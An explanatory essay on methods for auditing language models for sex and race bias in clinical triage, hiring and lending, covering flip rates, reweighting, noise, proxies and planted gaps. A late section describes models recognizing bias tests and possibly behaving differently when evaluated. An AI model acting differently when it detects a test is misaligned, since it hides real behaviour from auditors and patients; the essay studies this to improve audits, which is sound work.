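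The measured disparity depends on the prompt. When DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned step by step, its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, an apparent improvement, but its flip rate rose to 57.5% and the disadvantage for women nearly doubled. GPT-4.1 Nano was close to balanced, but when the prompt told it to ignore demographics, it put men at a disadvantage of 4.2 points. Under step-by-step reasoning, Gemini-3-Flash put 93% of patients in level 1, which left almost no room for a difference, so its zero isn't evidence of fairness.

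In these figures, a flip between levels 4 and 5 counts the same as one between levels 2 and 3. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the plain prompt, the share of patients in level 1 or 2 differed by 2.4 percentage points between the sexes, so roughly half of the net shift crossed the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

### Chest pain and psychiatric cases

Of the chest pain pairs that DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped, 91 went against the woman and 10 against the man, a ratio of 9.1. The ratio was 3.88 for neurological complaints, 2.41 for abdominal pain, 2.30 for other pain, 2.00 for respiratory complaints and 1.45 for psychiatric complaints. Gemini-3-Flash showed a similar pattern, with ratios of 4.83 for chest pain and 1.20 for psychiatric complaints. Young and Matthews had predicted that chest pain and psychiatric complaints would show the largest disparities, but only chest pain did.

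Assuming the eight complaints had equal numbers of pairs, about 1,170 each, DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped 8.6% of the chest pain pairs, below its average of 12.0%, with a signed difference of 6.9 points. Flip rate alone would make chest pain look like one of the model's safer complaints.

A smaller audit of the same model and prompt could have reported a serious bias against women or no significant difference, depending on which complaint it sampled. With 200 chest pain cases, it would have had a 92% chance of detecting the disparity. With 200 psychiatric cases, the chance would have been about 15%, assuming that psychiatric pairs flipped about as often as the other pairs outside chest pain. Reaching 80% power takes about 140 pairs for chest pain and 1,900 for psychiatric complaints.

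The disparity also varied with the patient's age. For Gemini-3-Flash, the published rates give a difference of 0.6 points against men at ages 18 to 44, 2.6 points against women at 45 to 64, and 3.9 points against women at 65 and over. GPT-4.1 Nano went from 1.1 points against men in the youngest group to 2.4 points against women in the oldest, so its overall rates are nearly balanced partly because opposite effects average out. Research on human care had found the reverse age pattern, with the largest excess of deaths after heart attacks among younger women. An auditor who followed that research and tested only young women would have missed Gemini-3-Flash's disparity against women.

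### Reweighting to actual visits

The 4.4-point average for DeepSeek-V3.1 gives every complaint equal weight. At the actual hospital, general medical complaints such as fever and fatigue make up 40.6% of visits, and chest pain makes up 8.0%. To estimate the average for actual visits, the auditor multiplies each complaint's signed difference by its share of visits and adds the results.

Young and Matthews give DeepSeek-V3.1's counts only for chest pain, but the other figures can be reconstructed roughly:

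1. A flip rate of 12.0% and a ratio of 2.15 imply about 766 flips against women and 356 against men, a net 410.
2. Chest pain accounts for 101 of these flips, and for a net 81.
3. Spreading the remaining flips evenly over the other seven complaints gives each about 146.
4. The published ratios then imply a net 279 for the five complaints that have one.
5. That leaves a net 50 for trauma and general medical complaints, or 25 each if they split it evenly.

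| Complaint | Share of visits | Ratio | Signed difference in points | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medical | 40.6% | not given | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Abdominal pain | 13.7% | 2.41 | 5.2 | 0.71 |
| Trauma | 10.8% | not given | 2.1 | 0.23 |
| Neurological | 9.0% | 3.88 | 7.4 | 0.66 |
| Chest pain | 8.0% | 9.10 | 6.9 | 0.55 |
| Psychiatric | 6.8% | 1.45 | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| Respiratory | 6.2% | 2.00 | 4.2 | 0.26 |
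| Other pain | 4.9% | 2.30 | 4.9 | 0.24 |

The reweighted average is 3.7 points. It would be 3.0 if the whole net 50 came from trauma and 4.3 if it all came from general medical complaints. The conclusion that DeepSeek-V3.1 disadvantages women still holds, but the most common complaint has the largest effect on the size of the disadvantage, and the audit reports no ratio for that complaint.

Reweighting reduces precision because a few heavily weighted pairs determine much of the result. With these weights, the 9,346 pairs give about as much precision as 5,300 pairs from a simple random sample of visits. The sample also needs reweighting by severity, since level 3 patients make up 53.6% of visits but only about a fifth of the pairs in a balanced sample. Applying both sets of weights would reduce the equivalent sample to roughly 2,600 pairs.

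### Why an average depends on the mix

Political scientists have the same problem in *conjoint experiments*, which ask people to choose between invented profiles whose attributes vary at random. These experiments usually estimate the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over the joint distribution of all the others (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). Most researchers make every profile equally likely, so the average includes many profiles that are rare in real life.

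In one such experiment, voters chose between candidates who differed in 13 attributes. Being a woman lowered a candidate's chance of winning a vote for Congress by 0.09 percentage points, which is effectively zero. A reanalysis in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) shows that this result depended heavily on the mix of candidates. Two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators. Being a woman lowered the chance by 1.98 points when attributes were as common as they were among real Republicans, and raised it by 5.69 points when they matched those of real Democrats.

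For any two mixes of cases,

difference between the averages = Σ (share in mix 1 − share in mix 2) × effect in that kind of case

where the sum runs over all kinds of case. If the effect is the same in every kind of case, the mix doesn't matter. This happened with the presidential candidates in the same experiment, where being a woman cost about the same under all three mixes. If the effect varies, as it did between chest pain and psychiatric complaints, no average is correct for every hospital.

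Choosing a realistic mix of profiles in advance gives more precise estimates than correcting for an unrealistic mix afterwards. For the Democratic mix, with both kinds of election combined, de la Cuesta and colleagues got a 95% interval 6.1 points wide by reweighting the original data. A simulation that used realistic profiles from the start gave an interval 2.2 points wide.

They also explain when an auditor can reweight each attribute separately. In triage, knowing how common each complaint and each triage level is would be enough if severity affected the gender gap equally for every complaint. Otherwise the auditor needs the share of every combination, such as level 2 chest pain. Hospital records contain those shares.

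### Noise, names and missing information

Young and Matthews measured the noise floor for only one of the five models. They sent 500 vignettes to Gemini-3-Flash twice, and the answers differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%). But they sent these requests through OpenRouter, while the model's main answers came from a different hosting service, Ollama Cloud.

The audit contains a better measurement of noise, though the paper doesn't treat it as one. A further version of the prompt removed the name, age and gender, which made the two vignettes in each pair identical, so any flip was noise. The flip rates were 0.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, 4.8% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 11.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 13.5% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and 63.5% for Nemotron-3-Super. These rates may not apply exactly to the plain prompt, since removing the patient's age changes the task.

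Even so, they undermine the paper's first conclusion, that all five models are sensitive to gender because their flip rates exceed 5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped as often when nothing changed as when the patient's gender did. The evidence against it is the direction of its flips, because noise favors neither sex, and a split of 766 to 356 is about 12 standard errors from even. (A modest shift hardly changes the flip rate, as the formula for repeated runs shows.)

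The paper also credits the removal of identity with lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio from 2.15 to 1.00. That result was almost inevitable, because removing identity makes the two texts in a pair identical and so guarantees equal treatment within the pair. The effect on accuracy is more informative. DeepSeek-V3.1's exact agreement with the nurses' levels fell from 36.4% to 31.5%, perhaps partly because the text no longer included the patient's age.

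Further tests changed the gender word and the name separately. For DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender word flipped 11.0% of decisions, and replacing the name with another of the same gender and race flipped 9.9%. The name flips were probably noise, since the ratio of flips in one direction to flips in the other was 1.02. For the gender word, the ratio was 1.57, a signed difference of 2.4 points. Changing both the gender word and the name gave a signed difference of 4.4 points, perhaps because the word "man" signals gender less clearly when the patient is called Keisha than when he is called DeShawn.

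For Gemini-3-Flash, changing only the gender word flipped 19.2% of decisions and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when the name matches the gender word. A simpler explanation is a difference between the services that ran the model. The researchers ran the gender-only and name-only tests on OpenRouter but compared the results with original answers from Ollama Cloud, and a difference between the two would add flips regardless of what changed in the prompt.

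The claim that age accounts for some of DeepSeek-V3.1's bias is also doubtful. It is based on a test that removed name and gender but kept age, in which the ratio was still 1.25. That test compared each new answer with the answer to the original vignette, which stated the patient's gender, so an effect of gender alone would produce a ratio other than 1.

Hospital outcomes would not have revealed the disparity. Among patients whom DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned to the same level, the hospital's admission rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A net shift of about 4 pairs in 100 moves too few patients to change those rates much.

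The vignettes also leave out much of what a triage nurse uses, including how the patient looks, breathes and walks, what a relative or ambulance crew reports, and how the symptoms developed. Nothing in the audit supports the researchers' description of their estimates as a lower bound on the bias in richer encounters. More information could give a model more stereotypes to act on, or it could settle the borderline cases in which identity now makes a difference.

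### Random samples and chosen cases

Auditors use *purposive sampling* when they write cases or pick them because they are difficult or typical. It is efficient for finding a disparity, as the 140 chest pain pairs show. But nobody knows how many real patients each chosen case represents, so the result can't be weighted to give a hospital average. A random sample from each category, like the one in the Boston audit, has known weights. It also avoids most of the clustering that limits small case sets, because nearly every pair comes from a different visit.

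An auditor can use both methods, drawing a random sample to estimate the average disparity and adding a chosen set of borderline or high-risk cases to look for disparities that the average would hide. The auditor should keep the two results separate, because including the chosen cases would distort the estimated average.

The 9,346 pairs come from a random sample of records at one Boston hospital. They allow a precise estimate of how the models treat patients described in those records, but no estimate of how much the result varies between hospitals.

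### Bordeaux and Boston

In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a stand-in for triage nurses. They trained the model on half of the records from 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital to predict the triage level the nurse had chosen. A second model rewrote the other half with the patient's sex reversed, and the first model predicted a level for both versions of each record.

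The trained model changed its prediction in 8.4% of pairs. It gave the female version the less urgent level more often than the male version, by a net 1.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 1.3). The researchers repeated the procedure on about 76,000 visits to the Boston hospital, where the prediction changed in 28.2% of pairs and the net difference was about 2.2 points.

The abstract gives 2.1% for Bordeaux instead of 1.1% because it adds the shift when male patients are changed to female to the shift when female patients are changed to male. The paper explains that this sum counts the same difference twice. Young and Matthews cite the 2.1% and call the bias in their own models substantially larger, but they compare a percentage with ratios of 1.11 to 2.15. In signed differences, four of their five models are within 2 points of zero, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 is clearly further from balance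 than the Bordeaux model.

The Bordeaux result applies to nurses' recorded decisions only as far as the model imitates them faithfully. The disparity appeared almost entirely in records from female nurses, which suggests that it does, because a bias that came only from the model's earlier training would have no obvious reason to vary with the nurse's sex. Still, Guerra-Adames and colleagues did not have clinicians re-triage the altered records, and they don't claim to have shown bias at the bedside. The result also doesn't predict how a language model not trained to imitate these nurses would triage the same patients.

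The difference between 1.1 and 2.2 points can't be attributed to country or language, because the Boston and Bordeaux data differed in too many other ways. The Boston text came from discharge notes, written after treatment, although the researchers tried to remove information a triage nurse couldn't have known. They excluded level 1 patients in Bordeaux and level 5 patients in Boston. The triage scales also differ. A move from level 3 to level 4 in Boston may mean only that the patient needs fewer tests, while in Bordeaux it means a longer target time to see a doctor.

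The researchers also extrapolate the result to France's 20.9 million emergency visits a year. If women make 48% of these visits, 1.1% of their visits comes to about 110,000 less urgent assignments a year. The researchers warn that this is not a count of harmed patients. The estimate also assumes that the rest of France has the same mix of patients and triage habits as Bordeaux, which can't be confirmed with records from one hospital.

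### Children's records and handbook cases

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* audits triage decisions for children. Its 352 hospital cases came from a collection of about 117,600 visits, but the researchers kept only visits with detailed, fairly complete notes. The data also exclude most level 1 patients and visits that were mainly about behavioral health. The results may therefore not hold for visits with short, hurried notes, and they don't cover children in psychiatric crisis.

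The researchers ran the same test on 245 vignettes in the style of the triage handbook. Adding a phrase about race or language left GPT-OSS-120B's decision unchanged in 47.2% of the hospital tests and 73.7% of the handbook tests. The phrases moved a net 10 patients in 100 to a more urgent level in the hospital cases, compared with a net movement of less than 1 in 100 in the handbook cases. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because the model gave identical answers in five repeated runs of the hospital cases. An auditor who used only handbook cases would have greatly underestimated how strongly the model responds to such phrases.

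The researchers' fine-tuned triage model was stable on both sets, with 95.4% and 96.5% of decisions unchanged. But its training data also included 245 handbook-style vignettes. If the audit tested the model on these same vignettes, its stability on them is weak evidence of stability on new cases.

All these figures compare a vignette that has an added phrase with one that has none. Comparing two added phrases is closer to a counterfactual pair. The original Qwen2.5-7B model moved a net 9.4 patients in 100 to a less urgent level when the vignette said the family spoke English, and a net 8.2 in 100 to a more urgent level when it said they needed an interpreter, a difference of almost 18 points. The phrases "White" and "Non-Hispanic Black" differed by only 0.3 points, so the language result would have predicted the race result poorly, even for the same model and the same children.

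### Untested specialties, hospitals and languages

A clear disparity in one setting shows that the model can make different decisions for patients who differ only in demographics. That is reason enough to test the model before using it elsewhere, but the disparity there may be larger or smaller. A null result is even weaker evidence about other settings, because there may be a disparity in a complaint or age group that the audit barely covered.

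The variation between complaints gives a rough guide to the signed difference in an untested specialty. DeepSeek-V3.1's signed differences in the reweighting table have a standard deviation of about 2 points, most of which is not due to chance. If a new specialty differed from these complaints no more than they differ from one another, its signed difference would probably be between 0 and 9 points. That range is too wide to be much use, and it could be wider still, because dermatology or oncology may differ more from emergency complaints than those complaints differ from one another.

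The auditor can reweight the Boston records to account for another hospital's mix of patients. If half of that hospital's patients had chest pain and the rest resembled Boston's other patients, DeepSeek-V3.1's average would be about 5.2 points instead of 3.7. This correction assumes that the model responds to chest pain patients the same way at both hospitals. Different abbreviations, longer notes or a different prompt could make that assumption false, and the auditor could not detect this by reweighting the Boston records.

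A new language changes the text of every case, so the auditor can't reweight the earlier results. In the six-language test of headache triage, the model recommended the emergency room in some of the English runs but never in Hindi, so even its threshold differed between the two languages. Cases that were borderline in English may be clear-cut in the new language. The auditor has to run the audit again, with a pilot to find the new threshold. If the flip rate stayed near 12%, about 490 translated pairs would be enough to detect a disparity as large as DeepSeek-V3.1's 4.4 points.

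## Tests of the audit method itself

An audit can also find opposite disparities in the same models depending on whether it asks for ratings or rankings. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to judge 600 requests for charitable aid, with names that suggested each claimant's race and sex. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, and Asian claimants 0.05 points more. When they ranked several requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White claimants and showed no gap between Black and White claimants.

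### Three domains and three answer formats

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each domain, they paired each of twelve invented applicants or patients with 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. Each of five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates with ties allowed. In the rankings used for the estimates, the four candidates differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position.

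The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, in every domain and format. None was significant after a false-discovery correction. The main test was whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring differed between ratings and rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17.

In lending, the models rated Black names 0.045 points higher than White names (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). This implies a p-value of about 0.002, which narrowly misses the corrected threshold of 0.0014 for the smallest of 36 p-values. If the family had included only the 12 rating contrasts, the threshold would have been 0.0042 and the lending gap would have passed. The hiring gap was almost the same size, at 0.047 points.

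For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than the narrow interval makes it look. Each race had 600 decisions, so changing a single decision shifts the gap by 0.2 points. The narrow interval implies that the models gave nearly every application the same decision under all 40 names, which happens when no application is close to the cut-off. In the oxygen example, twelve cases spread evenly over ten points of saturation are 0.83 points apart. For a model without random answers, a threshold shift of 0.2 points would have only a 24% chance of affecting any of them, and adding names would not improve that chance.

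### Published effects that the audit could exclude

Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests and set the margins to Lukk's two largest effects, an advantage of 0.090 rating points and a penalty of 0.067 rank positions.

| Domain | Rating gap for Black names (95% interval) | Rating effect of 0.090 points | Ranking effect of 0.067 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | excluded | excluded, after more data |
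| Lending | +0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | excluded | not excluded |
| Triage | +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | excluded | not excluded |

The triage rankings were much too imprecise to reliably detect a penalty of 0.067 positions. The minimum detectable difference was 0.232 positions, and a true penalty of 0.067 would have had about a 13% chance of reaching significance.

Lukk found the 0.067-position penalty for Asian names, but Vohra and Ravikiran rule out a penalty of that size in hiring only for Black names. They give no comparably precise estimate for Asian names, so the penalty could still exist in hiring. They also disclose that they collected the extra rankings after seeing their first estimate.

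They then ran Lukk's original aid requests through their own five models and found gaps in the same directions as the published ones, +0.193 rating points for Black names and −0.064 positions for Asian names, but both intervals include zero. If both true effects were zero, the gaps would still match both published directions one time in four, so this is weak support for their suggestion that the reversal depends on Lukk's materials.

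### Planted disparities

A null result is more convincing if the same analysis can find a gap that the auditor knows is there. Vohra and Ravikiran inserted gaps of known size into the triage ranking data and ran their analysis on the altered data.

| Planted gap (rank positions) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
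| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably recovered the gaps of 0.25 and 0.50 positions. It could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, and the disputed penalty of 0.067 lies between those two.

One recovery at each size gives only a rough idea of power. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which looks for the kinds of question that language models get wrong, instead uses simulations that raise the error rate for one kind of question from 40% by a known amount, to see how large an increase the audit can detect. To measure false alarms, it shuffles the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern the audit then finds is a false alarm. A demographic auditor could measure false alarms by randomly swapping the two identities within each pair.

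Adding a known gap to the recorded answers tests the statistical analysis, but not whether the cases can reveal a disparity. Suppose every patient in an audit has an oxygen saturation of either 84% or 98%. The auditor could add a 10-point gap to the answers and recover it, even if these saturations were too far from the model's cut-off to reveal a shift in it between groups. In a more demanding test, the auditor would instruct the model to use different cut-offs for the two groups and check whether the whole audit detects the difference.

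### An apparent gap of −0.32

Vohra and Ravikiran also published a detailed account of their own mistake, of a kind that counterfactual pairs are supposed to prevent. To see whether wording mattered, they rewrote the rating instructions and tested each version on 120 hiring vignettes per model. The first new version seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points relative to White names (95% interval 0.22 to 0.42).

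The error came from the schedule that matched names to applications. There were 12 applications and 40 names, and both numbers are divisible by four. If an auditor goes through two such lists in step, returning to the top whenever one runs out, application 1 gets only names 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Some applications can then get more Black names and others more White names. The published averages show the effect:

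1. In the main experiment, where every application got every name, the average baseline rating was 3.18 for both groups.
2. In the reworded test, the applications with Black names had a baseline rating of 2.96, and those with White names had 3.39. The Black names were therefore on applications that were already 0.43 points weaker.
3. With the new instructions, the average ratings were 3.01 and 3.43, a gap of −0.42.
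4. Subtracting the −0.43 that was already there leaves +0.01.

A regression that compared the same applications under both sets of instructions gave −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.06. Repeating the test with an equal share of each group on every application gave +0.01. The test of a second rewording had the same imbalance, but its first analysis happened to give +0.01, so the mistake showed in only one of the two tests.

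Dropping failed answers can cause the same problem. If a model refuses to answer more often for one group's difficult cases, the remaining answers for the two groups no longer cover the same patients.

### List position and realistic prompts

Candidates the researchers listed first gained 0.11 rank positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standard deviations, the gain was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The interval for the 0.045 difference runs from −0.167 to +0.057, so the data don't show which effect is larger. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this, yet they conclude that audit verdicts reflect how the audit is constructed more than demographic bias, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

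Position did not distort the demographic comparisons, because each race appeared equally often in each position. But if an auditor always listed the White patient first, the same effect would look like racial bias and would be larger than Lukk's ranking penalty.

The prompts in this audit were short, and a longer prompt can change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four open-source models showed hiring gaps of less than 2% with a simple prompt. When the prompt described Meta as the employer, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o favored Black candidates over White candidates by 6% to 9% in yes-or-no answers. The gap disappeared when the models explained their reasoning. It returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective, possibly because this instruction moved the cut-off closer to the candidates in the test. *Biases in the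 Blind Spot* (2026) found gaps in favor of women in five of seven models on the same hiring data.

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result on hiring therefore applies mainly to short prompts with reasoning turned off. When they turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. In Young and Matthews's triage audit, however, reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.1's disadvantage for women.

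### Labels, names and proxies

An auditor can indicate a patient's group with a label, a name or a proxy. A label, such as "a Black woman", tests how the model responds to a stated identity, and a name tests how it responds to one it would have to infer. A *proxy* is a fact that is more common in one group, such as a type of insurance, and it tests whether the model's use of that fact would put the group at a disadvantage.

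*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares several cues for the same groups. Three models received 14.8 million prompts in which users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The prompts indicated race through labels, names, African American English or the user's earlier conversations. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with intervals that didn't overlap. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

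The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from these figures. With so many prompts, even tiny differences can have intervals that don't overlap, and names and earlier conversations usually produced almost no racial difference. When a difference is close to zero, different cues will often give it opposite signs. But an auditor looking for a small disparity is trying to measure differences that close to zero.

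The models also linked some cues to race much more often than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from labels, 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. If a model treats only 20% of patients with Black names as Black, a disparity of 10 percentage points would shrink to 2, and detecting it would take 25 times as many pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether their models linked the names to race, so weak cues could explain part of their null result.

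A cue can also affect answers without conveying race. OLMo2-7B never predicted that a user was Black from African American English, but that cue produced larger racial differences in its answers than in any other model's. The wording itself probably caused these differences.

### Several names for each group

With one name per group, an auditor can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. Suppose the decision rates for different names in the same group have a standard deviation of ν. With *k* names per group, the choice of names alone gives the difference between two groups a standard error of

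ν√(2/k)

and adding cases doesn't reduce it. If ν is 2 percentage points, this standard error is 2.8 points with one name per group and 1.3 points with five. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 16 names per group, even with unlimited cases.

The choice of individual names can have little effect on an audit's results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, removing any one of the 40 names changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations. But in Young and Matthews's pain audit, one White man's name, Greg Baker, accounted for most of an apparent racial gap. Using several names lets the auditor check whether a result depends heavily on one of them, but it doesn't remove associations that all the names in a group share, such as an association with low income.

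### Ambulance arrival as a proxy

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 proxies with GPT-4o mini on 220 emergency records from the Boston hospital. Each proxy had a favorable and an unfavorable phrase, such as one for private insurance and one for no insurance. For about three quarters of the proxies, the two phrases led to significantly different average triage levels. Some proxies shifted the level in the same direction with either phrase, which suggests that the model was responding to the topic or the extra text, regardless of whether the phrase was favorable.

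Among patients with the same triage level, White patients arrived by ambulance more often than Black patients. Zhang argues that a model will therefore favor White patients if it treats ambulance arrival as a sign of severity. An audit that changes only a label or a name can't reveal this, because both vignettes in a pair have the same mode of arrival. The gap between the groups is the proxy's effect multiplied by the difference in how often the proxy occurs in each group. For example, if arriving by ambulance raises the chance of immediate assessment by 10 percentage points, and 40% of White patients but 30% of Black patients arrive that way, the gap is 1 percentage point.

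Zhang's phrases don't isolate the effect of arriving by ambulance. In one, the patient came by ambulance after delays in finding transportation, and in the other, the patient came by car after recognizing the symptoms promptly. Ambulance arrival may also be real evidence of severity, in which case a model could be right to use it.

### The objection to swapping a word

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that changing a name or label can't measure racial discrimination because it reduces race to its outward signs. If race is a social position that shapes where people live and how institutions treat them, then changing only a patient's name doesn't change the patient's race, and the audit measures only the model's sensitivity to a word.

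*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a résumé to illustrate the problem. Suppose a researcher changes an applicant's race from Black to White but keeps the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. The name and degree no longer mean what they did before, so they have not stayed fixed in the way the experiment requires.

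Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that these experiments need to change only a signal that tracks race outside the experiment, not race itself. A researcher who wants to know whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings can't turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The result is informative about authenticity because buyers normally rely on such listings.

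Weinberger's reply seems right for the narrow question of whether a given decision-maker treats patients differently after receiving information about their group. A threshold shift is one such difference. But the reply depends on the signal conveying race and little else. Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that auditors of language models can't assume this, since different signals of the same race often led to different answers.

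An auditor can also choose a broader comparison. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) distinguishes an effect with all other traits held equal from a *within-race effect*, which lets other traits vary as they do between real groups. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for Hispanic candidates by the first measure and a clear preference by the second. A similar triage audit could keep the illness fixed but let insurance and mode of arrival vary as they do among the hospital's patients. Its result would then include the ambulance effect. Leavitt shows both are legitimate causal effects, so an auditor has to say which one the audit measures and why.

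### When a model recognizes the test

A null result is weaker evidence about real use if the model identified the prompt as a test. Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 between claimants. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting different races, the median model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. Chance differences therefore don't cancel out, and a model that always splits the money equally has none.

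Lukk suggests that the models recognized the identical requests as a bias test, but notes that equal shares may simply be the right answer to them. Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings lend some support to the second explanation, because the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The researchers then started a new conversation with each model, showed it the request it had been given, and asked what the request was for.

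| What the model had judged | Ties | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |
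| One application | not applicable | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The multiple-choice question greatly overstated recognition. When asked it, the models identified a fairness test slightly more often when all the names came from one group than when race varied. The answers in the models' own words are more believable and suggest that models rarely recognize a test when they see one application at a time, as in most clinical audits. But these applications indicated race only through names, and a vignette that states the patient's race may be easier to recognize as a test.

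*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which a model's stated awareness of a test had little effect on its behavior, and another in which it caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

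Suppose a model treats both groups alike whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes half of the pairs. A true difference of 2 percentage points would then appear as 1 point. With 10% of pairs discordant, detecting the smaller difference would take about 7,850 pairs instead of 1,960. If the model recognized every pair, no sample would be large enough. The null result would show that the model can treat the groups alike, but not that it does so with real patients.

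### Which control catches which error

Most control conditions rely on the principle that a real effect should not appear where it can't exist, which *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes for experiments in general. If changing a patient's eye color changes triage decisions as often as changing the patient's race does, the auditor has no evidence of a response to race in particular. With a planted gap, the auditor instead checks that the analysis finds an effect that does exist.

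| Control | Error it can reveal | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of a vignette | Random changes that look like an effect of identity | A response to any added text |
| Irrelevant detail, such as eye color | A response to any change in wording | Cases too far from the cut-off |
| Another name from the same group | The effect of one unusual name | Associations that all the group's names share |
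| Identities exchanged at random | An analysis that produces too many false positives | Cues that the model doesn't link to a group |
| Baseline ratings of the cases each group received | Groups with different cases | Recognition of the test |
| Gap planted in the answers | An analysis that is too imprecise | Cases or cues that can't produce a gap |

An auditor can check whether the cases are close enough to the cut-off by changing a factor that should affect the decision. In the oxygen example, lowering every saturation by one point, in cases spread over ten points, should change about 10% of decisions. If almost none change, a null result for race or sex is weak evidence against a threshold shift. If about 10% change, the auditor can use that figure to convert a demographic gap into a threshold shift. A signed difference of 2 percentage points is a fifth of the effect of one point of saturation,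 so the threshold shift is about 0.2 points.
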